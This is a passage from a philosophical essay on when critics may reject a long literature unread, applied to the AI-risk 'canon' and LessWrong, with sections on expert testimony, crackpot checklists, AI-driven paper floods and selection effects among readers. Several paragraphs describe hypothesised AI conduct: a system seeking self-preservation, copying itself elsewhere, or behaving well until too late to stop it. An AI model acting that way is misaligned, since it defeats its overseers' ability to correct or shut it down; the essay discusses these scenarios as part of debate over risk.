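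Ballantyne's own argument, in a 2015 paper and in his 2019 book *Knowing Our Limits*, concerns unpossessed evidence, which is evidence a person knows exists but hasn't examined. In one of his examples, Sammy formed a view about free will years ago from a dozen articles and a couple of books. She then notices several dozen books on the question in a library. Some argue against her view, and she has read only a few of them. Ballantyne thinks she should now be less sure, unless she has a special reason to discount the books she hasn't read, as she might if a tobacco company had paid for them.

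A philosopher who replied to Ballantyne gives a sharper example. Pat, who is sixteen, reads *Science and Human Behavior* by B. F. Skinner, the best-known advocate of behaviourism. Behaviourism explains what people do by their history of rewards and punishments. Pat spends months looking for flaws in the book, finds none and becomes a convinced behaviourist. Then she hears that Noam Chomsky has attacked behaviourism and convinced some psychologists and linguists. She doesn't know what he said, but it would be absurd for her to conclude that he must be wrong because behaviourism is true.

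The same reply rejects all three arguments Ballantyne gives for his conclusion. First, he infers that people who lack most of the evidence have very likely missed something that would defeat their belief. But a specialist in the history of philosophy who knows that heavy smoking is linked to lung disease has missed nearly all the medical evidence, and has no reason to expect that any of it would change her mind. Second, he worries that people's evidence is rarely a random sample. But a student of free will would learn more from twelve classic articles recommended by specialists on opposing sides than from twelve random ones. Third, he treats a sign that some body of evidence would defeat a belief as a reason to doubt the belief, whatever evidence one has. That is far too strong, since a lopsided enough selection of evidence can make almost any true claim look doubtful.

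According to this reply, Pat should worry because the person with the evidence is Chomsky, a "respectable inquirer", meaning someone with a reasonable chance of interpreting the evidence correctly and a real chance of being right. If such a person has evidence that Pat lacks and thinks it refutes her view, she should stop taking the view for granted. She could take it for granted again if a reliable source told her that Chomsky's arguments fail, or if she learned that he had a long record of bad refutations. Someone who comes across an 1865 book arguing that the earth is flat needs no such reassurance, because its author was not a respectable inquirer.

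Fantl, in a review of *Knowing Our Limits*, distinguishes two ways of answering an objection. A targeted answer identifies the flaw, such as the division by zero in the false proof. A holistic answer is that there must be a flaw somewhere, given everything else one knows. Fantl thinks Ballantyne has shown only that people usually lack targeted answers, and that to show they lack holistic ones, Ballantyne would have to weigh the total evidence on each question separately. The point is fair, but it also counts against Fantl, because nobody can claim a holistic answer about AI without weighing the total evidence on that question.

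Goldberg's argument in *Unpossessed evidence revisited* may be a bigger problem for Fantl than for Ballantyne. Harman described cases in which evidence that people do not have undermines their knowledge, and some philosophers now cite these cases to show that such evidence can also make a belief unjustified. Goldberg argues that Harman would have rejected this, because Harman thought the people in these cases were still justified even though they lacked knowledge. If Harman was right, an unread text could take away a critic's knowledge while leaving the belief reasonable. Fantl lets critics disregard a text only if they have knowledge, so this critic could keep the belief but could not disregard the text on Fantl's grounds.

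### A researcher who thinks ruin very unlikely

Suppose a machine-learning researcher has trained language models for ten years, puts the chance that AI will kill everyone at 1 per cent and has read none of the canon. Fantl's permission applies only if the researcher knows that the AGI ruin argument's conclusion is false, which is what the two sides disagree about. Fantl himself says that nobody can grant that a person knows something and still object to their closed mind about it, but the canon's defenders will not grant that the researcher knows. They could also claim the permission for themselves, since anyone who knew that advanced AI would probably kill everyone would be entitled to ignore the researcher.

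The researcher probably does not know that the argument's conclusion is false. A high probability is not enough for knowledge, since someone who holds one of a hundred lottery tickets does not know before the draw that it will lose. Ballantyne's worry about unrepresentative experience also applies, because the researcher's sense of what is obvious comes from the models of the past ten years, while the argument is about more capable ones. Under Fantl's principle about acting on knowledge, someone who knew that AI would not cause this catastrophe should be willing to spend nothing on preventing it. A researcher who favours even modest precautions is treating the question as open.

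A researcher's lack of expertise justifies discounting only some arguments. The researcher may be a novice in decision theory and can discount a clever argument that relies on it. But the researcher is an expert on how training shapes a network, so failing to find a flaw in a claim about that would count heavily in the claim's favor.

The argument about respectable inquirers fits this case better. Some well-qualified people have read much of the canon and think it largely right, so the researcher should not assume they are wrong. Someone who says 1 per cent isn't assuming that, but the estimate may still be too low. Probability theory partly settles whether it is. A coherent person's present estimate must equal the average of the estimates they might have after reading, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose the researcher sees one chance in twenty that the canon would bring them to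 15 per cent, and expects to stay at 1 per cent otherwise. The average is then 1.7 per cent, so the researcher should adopt that estimate before reading anything. To stay at 1 per cent now, they would have to expect their estimate to fall to about 0.26 per cent if the canon didn't convince them.

This works only if the researcher expects to change their mind for good reasons. If skilful writing would bring them to 15 per cent whether or not the claim was true, expecting to be persuaded gives them no reason to change their estimate now.

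They should also make the adjustment only once. The reply to Ballantyne illustrates this with hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that can make people think badly without noticing. The possibility of hypoxia should perhaps make everyone very slightly less sure of everything, but it would be silly to repeat the adjustment until no beliefs were left.

Without limits of this kind, Ballantyne's demand would unsettle nearly every opinion. The researcher has not read most of economics, theology or the literature on UFOs, and neither have the canon's defenders. Reading the canon would not solve the problem, because there are also unread rebuttals to it and replies to those. Ballantyne says he is not arguing for scepticism, but Fantl expects his method to push many people towards it. Stoutenburg thinks Fantl leaves readers to choose between scepticism and dogmatism. On a question like AI risk, people can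 avoid much of this by giving a probability instead of claiming to know. The unread canon is then one more reason to adjust that probability, though probably not by much.

### The Courtier's Reply

The best-known dispute over rejecting a literature unread concerns *The God Delusion* (2006), in which the biologist Richard Dawkins argued that God almost certainly does not exist. Reviewers complained that he knew very little theology, and the literary critic Terry Eagleton asked whether he had read Rahner on grace or Moltmann on hope. In December 2006 PZ Myers answered such critics with the Courtier's Reply, a satire in which a naked emperor's courtier is indignant that Dawkins has not read Count Roderigo of Seville on the leather of the emperor's boots. Dawkins quoted nearly all of it in the preface to his book's paperback edition, according to *A Case of Atheistic Fundamentalism?* (2009),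 a post by the philosopher Eric Reitan on The Piety That Lies Between.

In 2010, Luke Muehlhauser took Dawkins's side. He wrote that if there is no creator, it does not matter whether Rahner or somebody else best describes the creator's grace. Two years later, he answered Karnofsky on behalf of the Singularity Institute.

Reitan answers that theology does much more than list God's properties. At its best, it interprets human experience as a whole. Choosing between a religious interpretation and an atheist one means comparing how well they make sense of experience and guide people's lives, which nobody can do while ignoring the most carefully developed versions of one side. Reitan also accuses Myers of inconsistency. When a commenter argued that one reviewer's complaints went beyond the existence of God, Myers told the commenter to go away for not having read *The God Delusion*, and called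 it dishonest to criticise unread books.

Reitan is right that a fair comparison needs the best version of each side. But an astrologer could say the same about astrology, and Dawkins points out that most people reject astrology and fairies without studying the best case for either.

Victor Reppert, also a philosopher, gives a more useful answer in Dangerous Idea's *The Courtier's Reply* (2011). He asks which parts of theology bear on the critic's own argument. Dawkins can probably ignore the difference between Arianism and orthodox views of the Trinity. But a critic who claims to refute every first-cause argument by asking who made God needs to know what defenders of these arguments say. They do not usually say that everything has a cause. Some say that whatever begins to exist has one, and others that only contingent things, which might not have existed, need one. Asking who made God refutes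 neither claim. Similarly, a critic who attacks the morality of the Bible needs to know how educated believers interpret the passages. A comment under the post, apparently by Reppert, admits to lacking the time to consider everyone's claims fairly, but says that anyone who writes a book calling a belief a delusion should do the homework.

Some unbelievers also think the satire proves less than its admirers suppose. The atheist writer Jeffery Jay Lowder, in Secular Frontier's *The Courtier's Reply as Post-Theistic Attitude, Not Fallacy* (2014), reads it as expressing how people feel when they find a belief absurd and keep meeting sophisticated defences of it. He thinks it fails to refute those defences. An agnostic, in Evolving Thoughts' *inherit the windbags*, objects that it assumes there are no forms of belief immune to the usual rebuttals, or that such forms do not matter. According to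 one of Reppert's commenters, the satire makes sense when one atheist tells another to study theology, since both already think the emperor is naked. When used against a believer, it assumes what it is supposed to show, a weakness that Fantl's permission shares.

### The test of the shared premise

Reppert's question suggests that a critic may skip the elaborations of an argument if every version of it depends on a premise the critic has rebutted. If the critic gives that premise a 2 per cent chance of being true, no version that needs it can have more than a 2 per cent chance of being sound, however detailed it is. Only a defence of the premise could raise that limit. Rebutting the most famous version is not enough when others exist. If three versions depend on three unrelated premises, each with a 5 per cent chance of being true, there is about a 14 per cent chance that at least one premise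 is true.

To use the test properly, the critic has to rebut the premise defenders actually hold, after looking at their best defence of it. This usually means reading only a small part of the whole. The critic can then reject only the arguments, since a conclusion can be true even if everyone who argues for it relies on a false premise.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why I'm Staying Out Of The Substack Religion Debate*, Scott Alexander declines to go through the arguments for theism from fine-tuning and miracles. He compares theism to the theory that aliens helped Napoleon, which he thinks historians can dismiss without weighing the evidence. A powerful hidden being who wanted a particular outcome could explain anything, he argues, so such theories deserve a heavy penalty before anyone looks at the details. He does examine one argument for exempting theism from this penalty, which is that God is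 simple because a mind without limits needs no further specification. He replies that by that logic a starship should be easier to build than a biplane, since it has fewer limits. He admits that dismissing whatever feels absurd would have ruled out nuclear weapons in 1900.

Alexander's penalty is for hidden beings that people invoke to explain puzzling events. The AGI ruin argument is a prediction about machines that companies are openly trying to build, so a critic can't use the penalty to dismiss it as another story about a godlike being and needs a different objection.

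The test works for the argument's starting point, AI that can do science at human level. A critic with good reason to think nobody will ever build such a system could skip everything in the canon about its goals, including all of *Planecrash* on corrigibility. The critic would have to defend that reason in light of what current AI systems can do, but could do so without reading the canon. That defense is much harder now than it was when Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences.

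Refuting a premise does not justify rejecting an argument unread when only some versions of the argument need that premise. A critic might show that the theorems about expected utility do not prove that capable agents will behave like maximisers. That would damage one line of argument, but it would not refute instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. An agent with inconsistent preferences can still work out that it will achieve little if someone switches it off. Similarly, a critic who shows that AI will improve gradually has answered the scenarios in which one system takes over within days, but not those in which people hand over control over many years. An error in the posts on quantum physics would matter even less, since the case about AI hardly depends on them.

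Like "who made God?", the objection "we can just unplug it" seems to refute every version of the argument for AI risk at once, but defenders have a standard answer. They say that a system capable enough to be dangerous would expect the attempt and act first, perhaps by copying itself elsewhere or by behaving well until it was too late to stop it. This answer may be wrong, but a critic who relies on the objection has to address it, and can learn it by reading a page or two.

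Karnofsky's objection about tools and agents came closer to passing. He picked an assumption that he thought the whole case depended on and looked for the best defence of it, which he could do without reading the Sequences.

It is hard to find out what every version of an argument needs without reading every version. Anyone in the crowd could see that the emperor had no clothes, but nobody can yet inspect the AI systems that the ruin argument describes. Critics therefore depend on defenders to list the premises and say which are optional. If defenders won't do this, critics can still reject the versions they have encountered, as long as they say which ones. Defenders may then answer that their own argument is different. In the religious dispute, according to Secular Frontier's *Jerry Coyne on Atheists Criticizing Other Atheists*, Muehlhauser accepted "that's not my theology" as a legitimate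 reply, but added that the criticism was then probably meant for someone else. If a defender produces a version without the rebutted premise, the critic should read it before calling it wrong too, but still need not read the rest of the canon.

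## Judging a long text by its outward signs

A critic who hasn't read a text still has to estimate whether it is sound, if only to decide how much it should lower their confidence. They have to base that estimate on things like who wrote the text, who agrees with it and how the author's earlier claims turned out. The short blog post *Indicators of a crackpot paper* points out that fans of a book can always tell others not to judge it before reading it. Its author favours shorter and better-known works, but regrets having no better method.

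### Goldman's five sources

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) looks for a better method. He imagines a novice who hears two experts contradict each other and can't assess either one's technical reasons. The novice can still consider how each performs in argument, how many other experts agree with each, what credentials they have, what they stand to gain, and how often they have been right before. For the alignment texts, this evidence changed greatly between 2012, when Karnofsky published his critique, and late 2026.

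A novice can't check a rebuttal, but can notice when one side always has one and the other often doesn't. Goldman treats this as a fallible sign of greater expertise. In May 2012 this sign counted against the Singularity Institute, whose own director agreed that it had not clearly answered the question about tools and agents. By 2026 defenders have a reply to almost every common objection, and critics who are new to the subject often can't answer that reply. But Goldman warns that skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. People who have spent hundreds of hours on "we can just unplug it" will reply smoothly whether or not they are right. In the 2021 debates between Yudkowsky and other alignment researchers, which are a fairer test, neither side ran out of replies.

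Agreement among experts is useful only if they are at least partly independent. Suppose expert X believes a claim H, and Y agrees. Goldman shows that Y's agreement adds evidence only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

If X is twice as likely to believe a claim when it is true as when it is false, X's belief is evidence for the claim at a ratio of two to one. Followers who would copy X either way add no evidence, however many there are. A second, equally reliable expert who reached the same belief independently would raise the ratio to four to one.

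In 2012 most people who accepted the whole AGI ruin argument had learned it from Yudkowsky or people around him, so counting them told an outsider little. Karnofsky thought the Institute would have won more impressive endorsements if it had argued its case well. Since then Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most-cited researchers in AI, have warned publicly that the technology could wipe out humanity. Both had worked on neural networks for decades, so they were well placed to notice if the argument conflicted with how such networks behave. They are only partly independent, because others had been making the argument for years. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with them, thinks these fears are badly mistaken. Goldman thinks a simple majority settles little when experts are divided like this. Hinton has also put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, well short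 of "probably", so his support is better evidence that the risk is serious than that the canon has its size right.

Credentials have changed in a similar way. In 2012 Yudkowsky had no degree and the Institute had published little in refereed journals, whereas many people who now work on alignment have doctorates. Goldman regards a credential as another form of agreement, since authorities certify people who have mastered their methods and accept their basic facts. A doctorate in machine learning shows that examiners approved of somebody's work in that field, but it is much weaker evidence that the person can predict what machines smarter than people will do. This applies to both LeCun and Hinton.

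To show how interests matter, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs. Studies funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions 38 per cent of the time, and those funded by drug companies 5 per cent. In 2012 the Institute depended on donations from people worried about AI, so it had a reason to raise alarm, while its academic critics had little money at stake. Today AI companies and their employees have far more to gain from reassuring the public. Alarm also benefits charities that raise money to prevent disaster, and perhaps companies that want their products to seem powerful. Statements are most informative when they go against the speaker's interest. Hinton gave up his job at Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, which makes his warning harder to attribute to money.

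Goldman thinks a record of past success may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can't predict whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day can see whether the astronomers were right. The ruin argument's main prediction is badly suited to this test, because by the time everybody could check it, it would be too late. Outsiders therefore have to look at smaller predictions. In 2012 there were few, and Karnofsky complained that the Institute had passed up chances to test itself. In late 2021 Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano, who expected more gradual progress, gave 8 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Yudkowsky had given this result at least twice the probability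 Christiano had, so it favours his view of how fast AI progresses, but it isn't evidence about what an AI would want.

Other predictions are harder to score. Language models can discuss human values fluently, and some critics count this against the canon because they think it predicted that machines would misunderstand what people want. Defenders say the prediction was always that a capable AI would understand human wishes without sharing them. An outsider who hoped to avoid reading the old posts can settle this only by reading them.

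Overall, the signs were poor in 2012 and are mixed now. Even a modest improvement matters. In the worked example of the reading rule, evidence that is two and a half times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises the claim's probability from 2 to about 5 per cent, which is enough that readers should no longer ignore it by default.

### Two checklists for unread theories

Physicists and mathematicians have long received revolutionary theories from strangers, and some have written down how they sort them. The mathematical physicist John Baez became good at spotting cranks while moderating an online physics group, according to the introduction to a reprint of his list, *A Simple Method for Rating Potentially Revolutionary Contributions to Physics*. An early version was circulating by the time of NZ Skeptics' *The Crackpot Index* (1993), and the best-known version, Baez's *The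 Crackpot Index*, dates from 1998. It starts each theory at minus 5 points and adds 1 point for every statement widely agreed to be false, 5 for each misspelling of Einstein as "Einstien", 10 for opening with how long the author has worked on the theory, and 40 for a comparison with Galileo. The largest penalty, 50 points, is for claiming to have a revolutionary theory but giving no concrete testable predictions.

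The index is partly a joke, but it works quite well on people whom no specialist has ever corrected, because they tend to show several of these habits at once. It works less well on a polished writer with a false theory, and it would penalise some good critics. Baez gives 10 points for complaining that an established theory predicts correctly but provides no mechanism. Huygens and Leibniz made that complaint about Newton's theory of gravity, and Einstein's theory later gave a deeper account of gravity. *The PrimePages' Crackpot index*, Caldwell's version for a mailing list about prime numbers, partly protects serious authors by subtracting 5 points for each refereed publication in a closely related area.

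The index is also unfair to long texts, since Baez adds points for each false statement and doesn't divide by length. An author who makes one false statement every 10,000 words gets 100 points over a million words, more than a short rant would get for comparing its author to Galileo and making no predictions. For a fair comparison, a critic would have to score samples of equal length. Even then, the canon's score would depend mostly on whether the critic thinks it makes concrete testable predictions. A member of the Extropians mailing list, where Yudkowsky was active, recommended the index in February 1998 in *Crackpot Index* (1998) and suggested that the list's members take several of its items to heart.

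In *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (2008), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wanted to decide within ten minutes whether a supposed solution to a famous problem was worth reading. He feared dismissing another Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician, but also spending his life proofreading the work of cranks. His first sign is that the authors don't use TeX, the standard typesetting program for mathematics. He guessed that this alone catches at least 60 per cent of wrong breakthroughs. He named David Deutsch and Lov Grover, two pioneers of quantum computing, among the few exceptions, and a commenter immediately added the mathematician Cliff Taubes.

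The more useful signs concern content. One is that the method would also prove something much stronger and perhaps false. The paper that prompted Aaronson's post claimed a fast way to tell whether two networks have the same structure. Three of his commenters said it looked good, but it failed, and somebody later argued that its approach would also have solved P versus NP, a far harder problem. Another sign is a conflict with a known impossibility result. Aaronson rejected a paper or two unread because they conflicted with a result he had spent four months proving. His last sign, which he calls the slipperiest but often decisive, is that the techniques seem too weak for the problem. He compares this to being driven around Boston blindfolded for twenty minutes and then told that you are in Beijing. Even if you see Chinese signs and pagoda roofs, you have reason to doubt it because you never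 crossed an ocean.

Even experts disagree about how to apply these tests. One commenter said that a famous 2002 paper, which correctly showed how to test quickly whether a number is prime, failed three of them. Aaronson replied that he had seen a big new idea in the paper when he first read it.

Several of the signs count against the Sequences, which spend much of their length on standard material, seldom build on academic work and dwell on deep philosophical implications. But Aaronson had in mind papers for specialists, where somebody who has solved P versus NP doesn't need to define the terms. Yudkowsky was writing for people who lacked the background, and his purpose was to explain it. The Boston test is fairer. A critic who sees informal reasoning about agents used to conclude that humans will go extinct can reasonably ask which passage justifies so large a step, and read that one.

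Aaronson could improve his tests because mathematicians eventually find out whether a claimed proof is correct. He also mentioned the objection that computer-checkable proofs would make such guesswork unnecessary, but treated it as unrealistic. In 2026 some major proofs do come in that form, and a program can check them regardless of who wrote them, but no program can check the ruin argument.

### Fields that only insiders can judge

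Goldman's method requires that outsiders can at some point see for themselves that the experts succeed. In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen asks what happens when they can't. People who know nothing about engines can tell whether a mechanic has fixed their car. They can't judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and they can see that the reactors work. Nguyen calls a field a cognitive island if outsiders can't test expertise in it, either directly or through a connected field. He thinks morality and art criticism are plausible examples.

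On an island, people have to use their own judgement of the subject to choose whom to trust. Those whose judgement is roughly sound will find advisers who improve it, but those whose judgement is badly wrong will pick people who share their mistakes, take the agreement as confirmation and become more confident. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and stresses that it can trap people who are neither lazy nor dishonest. Appointing a referee doesn't help opposing groups either, since each will prefer a different one.

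Nguyen thinks expert advice can still be useful on an island. If an adviser keeps giving people arguments they had not thought of and come to find better than their own, they have some reason to think the adviser knows more. But this relies on their ability to recognise a better argument, which was already in doubt.

Only some claims about alignment can be checked against results. Claims about how training shapes today's models are connected to machine learning, where researchers can run experiments and outsiders can see that the products work. Claims about systems far more capable than people have no such test yet. On these questions, the LessWrong community tends to trust people who reason as the Sequences teach, so it will seldom accept someone who thinks the Sequences teach bad habits as a good judge. Its critics can choose judges in the same circular way. A researcher who regards the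 whole subject as science fiction will ask sensible colleagues for advice, but may consider colleagues sensible only if they share that view.

The best way to judge a canon isolated from testable fields is to start by checking the few claims that do connect to them. If the canon's authors are often wrong about present-day systems, outsiders have less reason to trust them about future ones. If they are mostly right, that is weaker evidence in their favor, because someone can understand today's models well and still be wrong about their successors.

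### How LessWrong screens newcomers

Since 2023, LessWrong's moderators have reviewed every new user's first post or comment before it appears, and they reject some. LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section* lists the standard reasons. Moderators can reject a post because its length and unclear opening made it hard to assess. They want the first couple of paragraphs to make the main point obvious and, ideally, indicate the strongest argument for it. They also reject posts that ignore earlier discussion or rely on strange premises without justifying them. They advise newcomers to start with something short, so that nobody writes thousands of words before learning of a serious problem.

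Fiction is harder to judge by outward signs. One moderator said he couldn't tell from a few paragraphs whether a new user's story was any good, and didn't have time to read it all. He wanted newcomers to first post something concrete and easy to evaluate, and to post fiction only once they had shown they suited the site. A colleague was more open to fiction but feared the moderator might be right.

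These are sensible rules for busy people, but much of the canon would fail them if it came from an unknown author. *Planecrash* would have to wait because it is fiction, and the Sequences take a long time to reach AI. The rule about strange premises is the most awkward, because Yudkowsky himself thinks that an author whose conclusion is many steps from common knowledge will look mad until the reader has followed every step. A moderator who reads only the opening can't tell whether a strange idea has a long but sound explanation or no support at all.

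Yudkowsky is well known on LessWrong, and its members have good reason to give him more of their time. But in 2012 he was a stranger to most machine-learning researchers, and his text was very long. They were entitled to ask him, as the moderators ask newcomers, for a short, concrete statement that deals with earlier work in the reader's own field.

The community therefore can't consistently object when outsiders decline to read its canon because of its length, its opening or its use of fiction. It can object when they also call the argument wrong, because a rejection under most of these rules doesn't mean a post is false. Unlike most critics of the canon, the moderators usually tell authors why they rejected a post, and they keep rejected posts on a public page where other people can look for mistaken rejections.

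### When length stops showing effort

A long text used to show at least that someone cared enough to write it. At 500 words an hour, a million words take 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. That much work was never good evidence that a text was true, as Baez's penalty for mentioning years of work suggests, but it did discourage people who weren't serious. Language models have removed most of the work.

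The effect is easy to see at arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's announcement of a new submission limit, reports 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris says that before AI, people could write papers only so fast, and volunteer moderators could restrain the few who far exceeded that pace. Since October 2026, nobody may submit more than two papers a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

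The astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) blames most of the growth on AI, which makes boilerplate papers easy to produce, but expects large collaborations to get round the limit by having different co-authors submit. Avasthi (2026) objects that rejected papers count towards the limit. She thinks moderators' spare time now determines how much science enters the record, even though researchers with AI tools can honestly get results in days. She disclosed that an AI had organised her post from her complaints.

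A monthly limit applies equally to good and bad papers, so it is a cruder filter than anything on Aaronson's list. arXiv also penalizes signs of carelessness. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors risk a year's suspension if a paper contains unchecked machine output, such as references to papers that don't exist. This catches people who didn't read their own work, but an author who deletes the false references can pass with equally bad science. Similarly, checking whether a paper misspells "Einstein" or wasn't written in TeX won't catch bad work by a language model, which will get both right.

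The table shows why screening gets stricter when many more texts arrive. Suppose 1,000 long texts arrive, each takes ten hours to read, and 20 are sound. A lenient check rejects 10 per cent of the sound texts and lets through 20 per cent of the unsound ones. A strict check rejects 40 per cent of the sound texts and lets through 5 per cent of the unsound ones. The last column adds another 1,000 texts, all unsound. The numbers are illustrative and exclude the time spent on the checks.

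| Policy | Sound texts rejected | Unsound texts read | Hours wasted | Hours wasted after the flood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 0 | 980 | 9,800 | 19,800 |
| Lenient check | 2 | 196 | 1,960 | 3,960 |
| Strict check | 8 | 49 | 490 | 990 |
| Read nothing | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the flood, the strict check saves 1,470 hours compared with the lenient one but rejects six more sound texts, a saving of 245 hours for each text lost. After the flood, the saving is 495 hours for each. A reader who would spend 300 hours to find one sound text should therefore switch from the lenient check to the strict one, even though the sound texts are as good as before. Six more honest authors then go unread because of what other people submitted. If machine-written texts pass the strict check twice as often as the old unsound ones did, the hours wasted under it rise from 990 to 1,490.

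LessWrong's current rules are meant to restore some of the lost effort. People who use AI to help them write should spend at least one minute per 50 words, leave out anything they haven't verified or don't understand, and vouch for everything in the result. They can put raw machine output in a collapsed section, provided the post makes sense without it. At one minute per 50 words, a million words would take about 333 hours, which is five times as long as reading them at 250 words a minute but only a sixth of the 2,000 hours they would take to write by hand. Moderators also can't easily check how long anybody spent.

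Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences long before a machine could have written them, so their length is still evidence that he took the subject seriously. A million words published in 2026 would be much weaker evidence. A reader would do better to ask whether a named person will take responsibility for every claim.

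## Why people who finish the reading tend to agree

Defenders of the canon often cite as further evidence that most people who have worked through the arguments accept them, while most of the scoffers have read very little. This may well be accurate, but in his essay *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?*, the economist Philip Trammell explains why it would be accurate even if the arguments were wrong. Doubters stop reading, so those who reach the end mostly agree. This is a selection effect, a pattern produced by who remains in the sample rather than by whether the arguments are right.

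### A chain of ten steps

A long argument requires its readers to accept many steps in turn. One reader finds the third step silly and stops there, and another stops at the seventh. Readers who stop don't become experts on the argument, so the experts are the people who found every step plausible.

Suppose an unsound argument has ten steps, and 15 per cent of the remaining readers reject each step and leave. Of 1,000 people who start, about 197 finish, and all of them agree with the conclusion. If a sound argument of the same length loses only 10 per cent at each step, about 349 people finish, and they all agree too. An outsider who asks only the finishers hears unanimous agreement in both cases, so cannot tell from their answers which argument is sound.

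The share of readers who finish is slightly better evidence of whether an argument is sound. A randomly chosen reader is about 1.8 times as likely to finish the sound argument as the unsound one, so learning that one reader finished would raise a 2 per cent probability that the claim is true to about 3.5 per cent. With results for all 1,000 readers, an outsider could easily tell 349 finishers from 197, but would also need to know that sound arguments lose 10 per cent of their remaining readers at each step and unsound ones 15, which nobody knows. A sound argument could lose 15 per cent if it is clumsily written and its subject is strange, and a false one could lose 10 if it is written well. Nobody has counted how many people started the Sequences, either. In LessWrong's 2011 survey, 23 per cent of respondents had read almost all of them, but these were people who liked the site enough to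 stay.

Some doubters do finish, as Karnofsky nearly did. If one in ten of the people who reject a step still reads to the end, 71 per cent of finishers agree with the unsound argument and 84 per cent with the sound one. Agreement from a finisher is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely if the argument is sound, while disagreement is about 1.8 times as likely if it is unsound. On these numbers, one finisher who disagrees offsets three or four who agree.

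The model also explains why defenders can feel that they have answered everybody. If each step loses 15 per cent of the remaining readers, the first loses 150 of the original 1,000 and the last only about 35. Each objection looks like a minority view, although four in five readers rejected something. Nuño Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, reports hearing from enthusiasts that newcomers each reject the case for their own peculiar reasons, so they can be persuaded, but only one at a time. We would expect this if the newcomers were confused, but also if the argument had a modest weakness at every step. If most doubters left at the same step, defenders would know which one to repair or explain better.

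People who finish the reading may also be more confident than they should be. A reader who thinks each of ten steps is 90 per cent likely has no reason to reject any of them. But if the steps are independent and the conclusion depends on all of them, it is only 35 per cent likely. Sempere, a professional forecaster, suspects that the case for AI catastrophe relies on this kind of chain more than its proponents admit. They answer that there are many separate routes to disaster, so multiplying the probabilities along one route gives too low an estimate. Sempere thinks both views deserve some weight, and complains that his friends treat the question as settled.

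Trammell's argument doesn't show that the canon is wrong. Nearly all students who finish a physics degree believe in quantum mechanics, and some who found it absurd presumably left, but quantum mechanics still works. The argument also depends on whether people leave because they are unconvinced or for unrelated reasons, such as being busy. If they leave because they are busy, the finishers are a fair sample and their agreement is stronger evidence. A commenter on Sempere's post gave both kinds of reason for not having read much about AI risk, saying that what they had read hadn't impressed them and that they doubted they could make any difference.

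The same selection effect applies to the sceptics. Machine-learning researchers who stopped at the second step mostly talk to colleagues who also stopped there, so their agreement is no better evidence than agreement among people who finished the reading.

### Who works on the other side

Sempere worries about selection among arguments as well as among readers. He says a small, intelligent community has spent years building the case for AI risk, and no community has put as much effort into the case against it. He quotes a member of his forecasting team, Samotsvety, who compares the situation to Christian apologetics. Far more people work full-time defending Christianity than attacking it, so a fair-minded visitor finds a prepared rebuttal to every common objection and few people who can answer the rebuttals. The team member admits that defenders of evolution also had prepared rebuttals to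 creationism, and that those defenders were right.

People who hear the case for AI risk and give it a one-in-a-million chance of being right will rarely devote a career to refuting it. The speaker imagines neuroscientists, engineers and policy specialists who are unimpressed and go back to their own work. Their objections would probably sound weak if they had to answer on the spot, but might be much stronger if they spent years developing them.

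A MIRI employee in research communications disputed this in the comments. Sempere had remarked that nobody draws a salary from a "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute". The employee replied that MIRI began as an organisation to speed up AI and came to fear it against its own interests. Its first big donor, the investor Peter Thiel, liked its optimism but stopped giving within a few years, when he decided it was too gloomy. The employee added that machine-learning researchers vastly outnumber the people who worry about extinction, and have money and reputations to protect. The employee also argued that a large supply of arguments for AI risk is what one would expect if the risk were real.

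The history is good evidence that money did not cause Yudkowsky's fears. It is much weaker evidence about the people who joined later, when they could be paid to worry about AI. The point about machine-learning researchers partly supports Sempere, because the employee thought those researchers' incentives also encouraged them to avoid the subject altogether. The employee conceded that opponents' efforts had been shallower, more like what people do to win an argument at the office.

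The employee's better reply was that an imbalance matters less as a debate gets older. Working ten times as hard gives one side a large advantage when people are looking for the tenth argument, but very little when they are looking for the thousandth. Suppose a decisive objection exists and each year of one person's serious work has a 5 per cent chance of finding it. Ten years of work would then have a 40 per cent chance of finding it, and a hundred years a 99 per cent chance. The disagreement is therefore about how much serious work sceptics had done by 2023. If it was nearer ten years than a hundred, the absence of a decisive objection was only weak evidence that none existed.

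Sceptics have since done more to answer the case for doom. In late 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a company whose critics say its work will destroy the world, published a long attack on it, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They complain that there is "no single text that unifies the AI safety community" for them to answer. They have an obvious interest in the outcome, but so do many people on the other side, and Sempere's complaint was that hardly anyone had a reason to do this work.

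Another commenter on Sempere's post, who worked for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, found the arguments persuasive but had already lowered their estimate of the chance of doom to about 5 per cent because of worries like Sempere's about selection. The commenter saw a drawback in this kind of discounting, since alarmed people who expect it have a reason to exaggerate. Somebody else asked why the answer was 5 per cent and not one in a thousand, and suspected that 5 per cent was just a polite way to say "can't rule it out". That seems a fair challenge, because a selection effect is a reason to give the finishers' agreement less weight but doesn't provide a probability. Sempere himself put the chance of doom at about 10 per cent.

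### Arguments that nobody can defeat

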